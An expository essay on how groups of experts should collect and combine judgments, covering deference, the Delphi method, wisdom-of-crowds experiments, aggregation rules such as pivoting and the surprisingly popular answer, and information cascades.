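In their model, researchers repeatedly choose which of several theories to test. The results depend partly on luck. Each researcher sees her own results and those of her immediate colleagues. A method of choosing theories succeeds if the chance that a researcher using it is testing the best theory approaches 100% over time.

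In one method, a researcher tests the theory with the best results so far, except that in round *n* she picks a theory at random with probability 1/*n*. Her random tests become rarer but never stop, so on her own she eventually finds the best theory. Suppose she also experiments less when she can see other people's results, so that with one colleague the probability falls to 1/*n*². She can then expect to make only about 1.6 random tests, however long she works. If her colleague uses the same method, a few unlucky results can leave both with an inferior theory forever.

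The opposite can happen when each researcher has a favorite theory. She tests it with probability 1/*n* and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, she may never try the best theory. But if every theory has a supporter, somebody keeps testing the best one, and if chains of colleagues connect the whole group, its good results spread until everyone switches to it.

Individual and group success are more closely linked under a stricter standard, which requires a researcher's method to find the best theory whatever her colleagues do. If every member's method meets this standard, the group is sure to find the best theory too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a group of researchers with favorite theories can succeed whatever outsiders do, even though none of its members' methods meets the standard on its own.

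These theorems concern what happens eventually and don't specify how long it takes, which matters to a laboratory with three years of funding. They also don't justify ignoring evidence, since the researchers who favor a theory still switch when another performs better. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge skepticism when people explain a real group's success by its members' irrationality. A manager shouldn't assume that a stubborn colleague is helping the group.

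### Whether a follower's agreement counts as evidence

If forty experts agree and thirty of them are following one of the others, an outsider has to decide how many opinions to count. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that when someone would accept whatever the leader said, their agreement adds no evidence. The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey reply that a follower's choice of whom to follow can itself be informative.

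Both are right, but about different followers. A follower's agreement is stronger evidence the more likely the follower is to agree when the leader is right than when she is wrong. The odds that the 80-percent leader is right are 4 to 1, and a follower who always agrees doesn't change them. Suppose another follower checks the leader's reasoning and agrees 90 percent of the time when she is right but only 60 percent of the time when she is wrong. This follower is 1.5 times as likely to agree when she is right, so agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 percent. Agreement from a member who judged independently and was right 60 percent of the time would raise the odds by the same amount.

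Choosing a leader can be informative in the same way. If two leaders disagree and a member who compares their arguments picks the right one 60 percent of the time, the choice is as informative as an independent vote that is right 60 percent of the time. It is much less informative if the member always follows the leader with the better record. An outsider could learn something about the leader's general reliability from that choice, but nothing new if they already know the record. Twenty people who rely on the same record therefore add no more evidence than one of them would, and twenty who follow someone because she is famous may add none.

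It isn't clear whether people give less weight to opinions that aren't independent. *Social influence and informational independence* notes that participants did so in one recent experiment but not in another. Anyone counting how many experts agree should therefore ask what each one checked before agreeing.

### When deferring is the better choice

If each of the 101 members needs a week to form an independent view, improving the group's accuracy from 80 to 98 percent takes about two years of combined work. That may be worthwhile for a decision about a whole research program, but not for choosing a supplier.

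No one can master every question. In *Why Think for Yourself?* (2022), Matheson describes someone who could try to work out the molecular formula of caffeine herself but is far more likely to bungle the measurements than her chemist friend is to be wrong. He is writing about novices, but members of expert groups are also novices outside their own specialties. Dellsén mentions astrophysicists who study cosmic rays and depend on particle physicists and mathematicians for results they cannot check.

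Consistency can also favor deference. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whom Dellsén quotes, argues that if I trust my own judgment because I am careful and capable, I must also trust people who are equally careful and capable. This is a good argument about what to believe, but it doesn't settle what a member should tell the group, because the group may already have those other people's judgments and need her own.

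Weak judgments can make a group less accurate, even when they are independent. If three people independently judge a question and each is right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 90 percent of the time. Adding two people who are right 51 percent of the time, with equal votes, reduces this to 83 percent. A majority vote needs 71 independent voters who are each right 55 percent of the time to match one person who is right 80 percent of the time, or about 1,770 voters if each is right 51 percent of the time.

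But people who defer needn't vote. Suppose only 51 of the 101 members have time to study a question. If the other 50 abstain, the majority is right 93 percent of the time. If they copy the leader and vote, it is right only 80 percent of the time, because whenever she is wrong, all 51 members who studied the question would have to be right to outvote her followers. A group can therefore let many members defer with little loss of accuracy, as long as it doesn't count their opinions as separate judgments. It should ask for independent judgments from those who know something about the question that others don't.

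### Acting on one view and reporting another

A member can also defer to others and still give the group an independent judgment. She can report her independent impression, which is what she would believe from her own evidence and reasoning before adjusting for what others believe. When she acts, she can rely on what she thinks is most likely to be true after hearing everyone else.

Dellsén defends a version of this using the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which means feeling it to be true, and accepting it, which means treating it as true for a particular purpose. A doctor who gives a second opinion sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and reports what the symptoms and tests suggest to her, even if she privately thinks the first doctor is more likely to be right. The patient learns more from an independent reading of the tests than from hearing the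 first diagnosis again.

In the opening example, each member could rely on the leader in daily work but vote based on an independent impression. The group of 101 would then be right 98 percent of the time, and members could rely on its answer instead of the leader's.

This arrangement only works if everyone knows which kind of opinion they are hearing. A manager who asks one member for the best available answer loses accuracy if the member instead gives an impression with a 60 percent chance of being right. Collecting 101 adjusted beliefs may amount to collecting the leader's opinion 101 times. Members also need to form their impressions before they learn what the leader thinks, since it is hard to set an opinion aside after hearing it. Collecting impressions early and disclosing who influenced whom both help.

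Incentives can also discourage people from judging for themselves. Someone who reports their own impressions, which are right 60 percent of the time, will be wrong twice as often as a colleague who repeats the view of a leader who is right 80 percent of the time. If the group judges people by how often they are right, it rewards the colleague, who contributes nothing new. Members who intend to act on the leader's view anyway may also see little reason to work out their own.

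Separating reports from actions helps less when a group is searching for a better theory or method. In the model with favorite theories, the group succeeds because somebody tests each theory. If researchers each report a different impression but all work on the leader's favorite, the group may have a good estimate of which theory is best, but it won't produce new evidence about the others.

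## Collecting estimates before discussion and combining them

A group that wants its members' independent impressions has to collect them before the members hear one another. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Each member privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. The members exchange estimates and reasons in some organized way.
3. Each member privately writes down a revised estimate.
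4. Someone combines the estimates, using a rule that the group chose beforehand.

When people answer one after another, the early answers can influence all the later ones. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) report experiments on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of companies' earnings. The experiments restricted what users could see about randomly selected stocks. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. In November 2015, Estimize became a "blind" site, where users make a forecast before they see anyone else's.

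Written reasons let other members check an unusual estimate and help the organizer notice when several people rely on the same source. Choosing the rule for combining estimates beforehand keeps the organizer from trying several rules and reporting the answer she likes best.

### The Delphi method

The standard version of this procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. A facilitator sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer without meeting. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median answer, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons people gave. The experts answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle or the facilitator reaches a limit set in advance. The median of the last round usually becomes the group's answer.

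Suppose most of a panel expects a project to take twelve months and one engineer writes thirty, explaining that a key supplier has a two-year waiting list. The others can check the waiting list and, if it is real, may raise their estimates a lot. Because they don't know who wrote the comment, the engineer's rank doesn't affect how seriously they take it. Anonymity also makes it easier for people to change their minds, since nobody sees them do it.

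People move toward the median just because it is the median, even when their estimates are anonymous. The estimates in a Delphi panel usually end up closer together than they began, and an organizer can easily mistake this convergence for progress.

### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied this drift in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and never saw one another's reasons. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40 percent of the truth. After each round, they learned nothing about the others' answers on two of the questions, saw the group's average on another two, and saw everyone's answers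 on the remaining two.

When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting the estimates above the truth and those below it and taking the smaller number, which is six when the truth is in the middle of a group of twelve. Seeing others' answers lowered this number by about one. The students nevertheless became more confident than those who saw no one else's answers.

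"Undermine" is a strong word for these results, because the typical student became more accurate and the group's average was no worse than before. The improvement follows from the diversity prediction identity. If the variance of the estimates falls while the group's squared error stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall by the same amount. The harm is to anyone who sees only the final round, in which twelve confident people give similar answers with no sign of how far apart they started. An organizer should therefore keep the first-round estimates and report their spread alongside the final answer.

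The group's error fell slightly, for a reason that may not apply to other questions. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average far above the truth. Students who saw that average raised their estimates, which happened to move them toward the truth. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues from a mathematical model that asking whether social influence is good or bad in general makes no sense, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and came to a similar view. They found that the effect depends on the distribution of first estimates in combination with how central some members are in the network.

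Whether a facilitator circulates every estimate or only the average may not matter much for accuracy. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) compared the two in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence and estimation accuracy* and found similar improvements. But in the Zurich experiment, the true value ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates when students saw only the average than when they saw every estimate, which is a reason to circulate the full list.

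### Discussing reasons in small groups

An experiment at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015 gave a much more favorable picture of discussion. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. An audience of 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again.

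The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3 percent on the questions nobody had discussed. In a repeat with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the first estimates from the auditorium.

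The comparison favored the groups in one respect, because the researchers used the mean of the crowd's estimates, though they first removed extreme outliers. The Zurich data show how poorly a mean can do with guesses like these, and a median of the 1,400 might have narrowed the gap. Within each group, however, the agreed answer also did better than the median of its members' first estimates, and better than six other simple rules, including following the most confident member.

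The two experiments differ in what people exchanged and in how many separate conversations the researchers combined. The Zurich students saw numbers, whereas the Buenos Aires groups could argue, and the students in the repeat mostly said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. In Zurich all twelve members of a group influenced one another, and the researchers measured that group's error. In Buenos Aires discussion made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors could still offset each other. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined three or more groups. Taking each revised estimate from a different group, rather than all five from each group, cut the error by another 26 percent.

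More recent work modestly supports the first explanation. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues repeated the experiment in text chatrooms with 125 groups of four. This time even single groups did well, with an average error of 0.72 on a standardized scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of their members' first estimates. The groups that did best tended to break the question into parts. One group, asked how many steps there are inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, compared it to a building of about twenty floors and guessed the number of steps per floor.

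The researchers then told 30 groups to work this way and another 30 to share their first estimates and combine them however they liked. In the groups that broke the problem down, the agreed answers were more accurate than 73 percent of the members' first estimates, compared with 63 percent in the other groups. The difference in error was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. In another experiment, people who broke problems down in groups ended up more accurate than people who did so alone.

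Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) separated the effect of sharing numbers from the effect of sharing reasons more directly in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, but with AI models instead of people. Three small models from different companies estimated how many disks were in photographed jars. Seeing one another's estimates made them more accurate, and discussing the question helped more. Discussion did not help groups of copies of one model.

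A laboratory could apply these findings by dividing twenty researchers into four groups, having each group discuss the question separately, and then collecting a private revised estimate from each researcher. In Buenos Aires, the average of such estimates was somewhat more accurate overall than the average of the groups' agreed answers. But all the human experiments used general-knowledge questions, on which people can often tell whether an argument is good. Discussion may help less when the most persuasive argument is wrong.

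### Mean, median or trimmed mean

If estimates scatter evenly around a center, the mean makes the best use of them. When independent errors follow a bell curve, the median of 100 estimates is only about as accurate as the mean of 64. The median does better when a few wild answers would dominate the mean, as they did in Zurich:

| Question | Truth | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
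| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 | 174 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 | 6,039 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 300 | 338 |
| Inhabitants of Switzerland per km² | 184 | 2,644 | 130 | 132 |

The median was closer to the truth than the mean on five of the six questions, and the geometric mean was closer than the median on five. The geometric mean is the average of the estimates' logarithms, converted back to the original scale, so the geometric mean of 10, 100 and 1,000 is 100. It suits positive quantities that people may misjudge by a factor of ten, such as costs or casualty figures.

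A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest estimates, often the top and bottom tenth, and averages the rest. It protects against typing errors and mischief while still using most of the estimates. Such protection is sometimes necessary, as when a few of the Zurich students entered absurdly high numbers, in some cases to see how far they could move the average.

Unusual estimates can also come from the people who know most. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) compared several rules for combining estimates on twelve data sets. The median had a larger typical error than the mean in ten of them, and the trimmed mean had a larger one in seven. The median's disadvantage was greatest in an experiment where people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads and only some had seen extra tosses. The typical error there was 12.8 percentage points for the mean, 13.6 for the trimmed mean and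 14.5 for the median, because trimming removed some of the best-informed answers. An organizer who has everyone's written reasons can do better than any automatic rule by asking the person with the extreme estimate whether it is a mistake or is based on something the others don't know.

### Pushing probabilities toward 0 or 1

Averaging probabilities can also produce too cautious an estimate when people have different evidence. Suppose two reviewers start by thinking that a project has an even chance of success. Each then finds a different, unrelated piece of good news, which raises her probability to 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone who knew both pieces of news should be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds of success by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 49:9, or 84 percent. With five reviewers and five such pieces of news, the right answer would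 be 99 percent, but the average would still be 70 percent.

Random error also tends to make an average of probability estimates too close to 50 percent. Someone whose evidence justifies 97 percent can err upward by at most 3 points but downward by far more.

Forecasters therefore sometimes "extremize" the average, pushing it away from 50 percent. A common way is to convert the probability to odds and raise the odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring the odds turns 70 percent into 84 percent and 30 percent into 16 percent.

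This correction produces overconfident estimates when people rely on the same evidence. If both reviewers had read the same piece of good news, the right answer would be 70 percent, not 84. With squared-error scoring, reporting 84 when the evidence justifies 70 raises the average penalty as much as reporting 70 when it justifies 84. The correction is riskier after a thorough discussion, because each revised estimate should already include what the others know.

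The safest way to choose the power is to find which one would have scored best on the group's past forecasts. Sometimes it will be below 1, which pulls forecasts toward the middle. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of collecting forecasts in a large tournament and used a similar recalibration. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, was more accurate than the simple mean of forecasts. But forecasts from teams beat the market once the researchers recalibrated them and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Because the researchers made these adjustments together, we can't tell from the result how much recalibration contributed. A group with no record has little basis for choosing a power and should probably leave its average unadjusted.

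### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking people what they think others will answer can tell us something about the information they share. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) built a voting rule on this idea in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. When they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes because it is a large, famous city there, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help, since people on both sides were about equally confident. But those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

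The rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose everyone knows that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would if it were not, and everyone starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. Each person then uses their own opinion as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who votes yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60 percent, and so predicts a yes vote of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent. Someone who votes no puts that chance at 20 percent and predicts 66 percent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60 percent say yes, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73 percent. "Yes" got fewer votes than people predicted and "no" got more, so the rule chooses "no".

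Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and prices of artworks. It made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for the trivia questions, where most people predicted a nearly even split. Art professionals know that most works are cheap, so each tends to guess low when unsure. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30 percent chance of putting it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The rule corrected for this by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from a half to about a quarter.

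The surprisingly popular method can fail when people underestimate how common a mistake is. If 5 percent of a group believe a false rumor and the group expects only 2 percent to believe it, the method selects the rumor because it is more popular than expected. The method also needs some people who know both the right answer and why others will miss it. A group is likely to include such people when the question is about state capitals, but less likely to when it is about the result of an experiment nobody has run.

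### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019) developed a related method for numerical estimates, called pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Each person gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's.

A large panel might be asked to forecast how many machines a company will sell. Everyone has read the same market report, with an estimate of 100. Each member has also spoken to different customers, and the estimates based on those conversations alone would average 140, the correct number. If the members give equal weight to the report and to their own customers, their estimates average 120. Adding more members who do the same won't help, because the report will pull their estimates down too.

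Now each member guesses what the others will say. She knows that they read the report but not what their customers told them, and her best guess about that is her own estimate. She therefore predicts a figure halfway between 100 and her own estimate, and these predictions average 110. People's guesses about others lean more heavily on shared information than their own estimates do, so the gap between 120 and 110 indicates which way the shared report pulled the panel. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the average away from the report by the size of that gap:

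minimal pivot = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess about others) = 120 + 10 = 130

Rilling proposed moving twice as far, which he called the neutral pivot. In this example it gives 140, the right answer, because the members gave half their weight to private information. If they had given it nine-tenths, the estimates would have averaged 136, the minimal pivot would have given 139.6 and the neutral pivot would have overshot to 143.2. Rilling proved that in a large crowd that fits this model, twice the gap is the furthest one can move without ever expecting to do worse than the simple average.

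In his twelve data sets, both pivots had a smaller typical error than the mean every time. The reductions varied widely:

| Task | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| Prices of groceries | 7% | 13% |
| Biased coin, some people with extra information | 16% | 27% |
| Trivia, five sets of questions | 4–14% | 8–25% |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 1% | 1% |
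| College basketball, round of 16 | 2% | 3% |

Basketball was the only task that involved predicting real future events, and it showed the smallest gains. Luck decides many games, so no way of combining forecasts could have removed most of the error in these forecasts. The groups were also large, with at least 46 people each. In a panel of eight, one careless guess about the others' answers could change the result a lot, and the neutral pivot would double the mistake. People must also make these guesses in the first private round, before they see the others' answers.

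Researchers are still proposing alternatives. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, use people's predictions of what others will predict to try to improve both group and individual judgments. In the largest recent test, *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) had 129 research teams submit methods for combining forecasts in four domains over six months. They concluded that the results cast doubt on how well the success of such methods can be predicted. A group that adopts one of these methods should also keep calculating the plain mean or median, and drop the method if it doesn't do better on the group's own questions.

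## Preventing early opinions from deciding everyone else's

Groups often don't collect their members' answers privately. People speak in turn at meetings, and researchers choose methods after seeing which ones their colleagues use. The first few opinions can then settle the question for everyone else, even if nobody is timid or careless. Economists call this an information cascade, in which one person after another rationally ignores their own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it.

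### How a cascade starts

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Suppose the members of a laboratory decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. They can see earlier members' choices but not their test results.

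1. Ann goes first and follows her test.
2. Bob can tell from Ann's choice what her test showed. If his own test agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Ann and Bob both adopted. Carol knows that Ann's test was favorable and that Bob's probably was, which makes the odds about 3 to 1 that the method is good. An unfavorable test of her own would only cut the odds to 1.3 to 1, so she adopts whatever her test shows.
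4. Dan realizes that Carol would have adopted in any case, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and adopts too, as does everyone after him.

Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol is in the same position Ann was in.

If the method is good, the first two members both adopt it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. The 0.85 is Bob's 70 percent chance of a favorable test plus half of his 30 percent chance of an unfavorable one. Both members reject the method with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and otherwise they split. Every later pair that starts afresh has the same probabilities, so the group ends in the wrong cascade with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. About one group in 2,400 gets through ten members without a cascade.

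The group is therefore wrong about a quarter of the time, whether it has twenty members or twenty thousand. If 101 members ran the same tests and voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 questions. Yet no member of the cascade makes a mistake by following the others, since watching them raises a late member's own chance of being right from 70 to 75 percent.

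Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with their own paper. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected it will lean toward rejection, and a third referee who hears about both rejections will lean further.

The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, retell his example of diners who choose between two restaurants and start out thinking that A is very slightly more likely to be better. If the first diner goes to A, a second diner whose private information favors B finds that the two pieces of information cancel, so she follows her slight initial preference and goes to A too. Everyone else does the same for the same reason. If B is really better and private information is right 70 percent of the time, there is a 30 percent chance that the first diner chooses A and everyone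 else follows.

The problem gets worse if evidence takes time or money to collect. Suppose each test takes an afternoon. Ann runs hers, but Bob has no reason to run his, because the most it could do is cancel Ann's result and leave him undecided, so copying her is always at least as good. Nobody after him has a reason to run a test either, so the whole laboratory depends on Ann's test and is right 70 percent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, finds that in several more general models people also stop gathering evidence before the group has learned the truth, even when gathering it takes only a little time or money.

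### Why new evidence can break a cascade

The thousandth person to adopt the method knows little more than Carol did. The 999 adoptions before hers provide only as much evidence as two early choices that happened to match, so she should think there is a 75 percent chance that the method is good.

This makes cascades fragile. Suppose someone publishes an unfavorable result from a test that is right only 60 percent of the time. The odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and the next member will now reject the method if her own test was also unfavorable. Her choice again depends on her test, so the people after her can learn from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of such public releases when private evidence is right 75 percent of the time. Without them, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. That rises to 86 percent with an average of one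 release per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

A manager who suspects that her group is in a cascade can help a lot by running one new test and sharing the result with everyone, even if the test is no better than those people have already run privately. She should also listen carefully to anyone who starts to disagree late, because that person may have unusually strong evidence.

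Public evidence can make a group less accurate if it comes before anyone has decided. Suppose a published test is right 71 percent of the time, which makes it slightly more reliable than any one member's private test. Everyone follows it from the start, so the group is right 71 percent of the time instead of the 75 percent it would manage without the test. The same happens if Ann speaks first and everyone knows that her test is right 71 percent of the time. The group does better if her test is right only 69 percent of the time. Bob then trusts his own test whenever they disagree, so later members learn what both tests showed, and the group eventually settles on the right answer about 80 percent of the time.

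### Counting copied opinions as fresh evidence

The people described so far understand that followers add no evidence. Eyster and Rabin studied people who miss this and assume that each earlier person relied only on private information. Someone who makes this mistake and sees a hundred people walk into restaurant A infers a hundred pieces of evidence in its favor, while a rational observer infers about two.

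The error compounds even when people state exact probabilities. Suppose the laboratory's five members say in turn how likely the method is to work, and each combines her own test with all the figures she has heard, as if they were independent. Ann's and Bob's tests are favorable, and the other three are unfavorable. Ann says 70 percent and Bob says 84. Carol also says 84, despite her unfavorable test. The fourth member says 97 percent and the fifth 99.9. The five tests together support a probability of only 30 percent.

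Carol has counted Ann's test twice, once from Ann and once through Bob. The fourth member counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. Ann's test always carries as much weight as all the others combined. If hers had been favorable and the other nine unfavorable, the tenth member would say 50 percent, when the right answer is about 0.1 percent.

This kind of cascade is hard to break, because one contrary report barely affects someone who has counted Ann's test 256 times. It also produces false certainty, which rational cascades can't do. If rational groups settle on the wrong answer 40 percent of the time, their average confidence can't exceed 60 percent. Eyster and Rabin simulated a setting in which rational people always learn the truth eventually, because they state their exact beliefs and sometimes receive nearly conclusive evidence. People who double-counted became certain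 of the wrong answer in 11 percent of the simulations. They can even be worse off, on average, than if they had never seen anyone else's opinion.

In *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, Dasaratha and He (2020) derived the exact chance of this failure. They let people discount earlier opinions, so that an opinion might count for, say, half as much as one's own evidence. If each person's private evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time, their formulas give these results for a long sequence in which everyone sees everyone before them:

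| Weight given to each earlier opinion | First person's share of the final opinion | Independent judgments the group is worth | Chance of certainty in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21 | 0.8% |

Discounting earlier opinions helps a great deal, but it slows learning, so people near the start of the sequence do worse. Unless the weight given to those opinions is tiny, a group of any size is no more accurate than a small committee.

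An earlier version of the paper (2018) reports an experiment on 260 groups of forty people, who guessed one after another which of two possibilities was true. In half of the groups each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing any given earlier guess, and in the other half a 75 percent chance. The last eight people in each group were right more often than people who saw nobody else's guess, by 12.6 percent in the groups that saw few guesses but only 5.7 percent in the groups that saw many. Averaged over all forty people, the two kinds of group did about equally well, because early members gained from seeing more guesses.

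### Whether people follow others too much or too little

Cascades form in laboratory experiments. In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then announced a guess about which urn it came from. Participants heard all the earlier guesses and earned money for guessing correctly. When the early guesses favored one urn strongly enough, later participants usually followed them, regardless of their own draw. In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded conformity, in which they observed substantial cascades.

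In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021), participants chose between two answers one after another. When they could see how many people had already chosen each answer, majorities were wrong more often, although individual answers became more accurate. The cascade model predicts both effects.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that participants were too reluctant to follow others. When following others would have paid best, participants stuck with their own evidence in most cases. The average participant gave it up only when the odds were more than 2 to 1 that it was wrong, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

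Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a flaw in how Weizsäcker's study estimated the odds at which participants gave up their own evidence. Using a corrected method and a slightly different set of data, covering 30,683 decisions, they put those odds at about 1.6 to 1. Participants followed others 60 percent of the time when they should have, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's study, and relied on their own evidence 92 percent of the time when they should have. People still followed others too little in these experiments, but the error was smaller than first estimated and cost them only modest sums.

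This seems to conflict with Kawamura and Vlaseros's committee experiment, in which members followed a shared hint far too often. Part of the conflict arises because Weizsäcker judged choices by how much they would earn the individual, while Kawamura and Vlaseros judged them by whether they would make the committee right. By the committee standard, a member can follow too much even when following is the better bet for her alone. A person who sticks to her own information can also lose money but help those who choose after her. In the 70 percent example, if everyone who faces evenly balanced evidence follows her own test instead of tossing a coin, and the others know it, wrong cascades fall from 25 to 16 percent.

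Eyster and Rabin also distinguish how much weight people give to others' opinions in total from how they divide that weight among them. I think this point matters more for anyone running a group. Someone can give her own evidence too much weight and still count the first speaker's opinion many times over when she weighs what others said. Telling people to trust themselves more or less won't correct that, because they need to know which of the opinions they have heard rest on the speaker's own evidence.

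Like the committee experiment, these studies leave out prestige, so a junior researcher who speaks after the head of the laboratory may follow the head's opinion much more readily than the participants followed earlier opinions.

### Changing who answers first and what they report

If all members answer privately and at the same time, no cascade can start. Members also regain a reason to gather evidence, since nobody can wait for Ann's test. But they have to answer without help from the others, which is a real disadvantage if each must act on her answer at once.

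A less demanding version keeps only the first few people apart. Banerjee noticed that this would help, as did Bikhchandani and colleagues. Suppose 21 members decide separately and everyone after them sees all 21 choices. The majority of the 21 is right 97 percent of the time, so later members can be right at least that often, instead of 75 percent. Each of the 21 loses at most five percentage points of accuracy by deciding separately. A group can reduce this loss by letting them revise their answers afterwards, provided it keeps the originals.

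When people have to speak in turn, the least expert can go first, so that the best-informed person hears the others before giving her own opinion. Someone has to impose this order, because the people who know most have the least reason to wait. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

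Having senior colleagues speak last protects the group only partly, because juniors can start a cascade among themselves. If the juniors are each right 70 percent of the time, a senior colleague who is right 74 percent of the time will join their cascade whatever her own evidence shows. One who is right 80 percent of the time will break it if her evidence points the other way. Speaking last also doesn't help if the juniors already know what she thinks.

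Another remedy is to let people say how sure they are, instead of only yes or no. If they can express this exactly, rational listeners can always learn something about their evidence from their answers. (Banerjee's model is an exception, because in it a near miss is worth nothing, so people copy an earlier answer exactly.) A few extra options may not be enough, and one extra option can backfire. Suppose members may answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" and lose points according to the square of their error, with "unsure" counting as 50 percent. Ann's test leaves her at 70 or 30 percent, both of which are closer to 50 than to 100 or 0. She says "unsure" whatever her test shows, so nobody learns anything from her, and everyone after her says the same. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error of the group's final answer drops from 50 percentage points to less than 20, according to the survey's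 calculations. But if private evidence is right only 51 percent of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

Evidence can be counted twice even when people report exact probabilities, if those probabilities include what they heard from others. In a group that understood this perfectly, listeners would use only the latest speaker's figure, which would already include all the earlier evidence, but few real groups work like that. It is safer for each member to report only the strength of her own evidence. Ann and Bob would each say that their test favors the method by 7 to 3, and the other three would each say that theirs counts against it by 7 to 3. Multiplying the five ratios gives the correct odds of 3 to 7, or a probability of 30 percent, regardless of the order in which people speak.

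This takes more work than giving a final opinion, and people may find it hard to separate their own evidence from what they have heard. Multiplying the ratios also overstates the strength of the evidence if two members relied on the same study. Sharing a reason or two is not enough either, since the survey shows that wrong cascades can last forever even when each person learns the private evidence of the person just before her.

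### Saying whom one is deferring to

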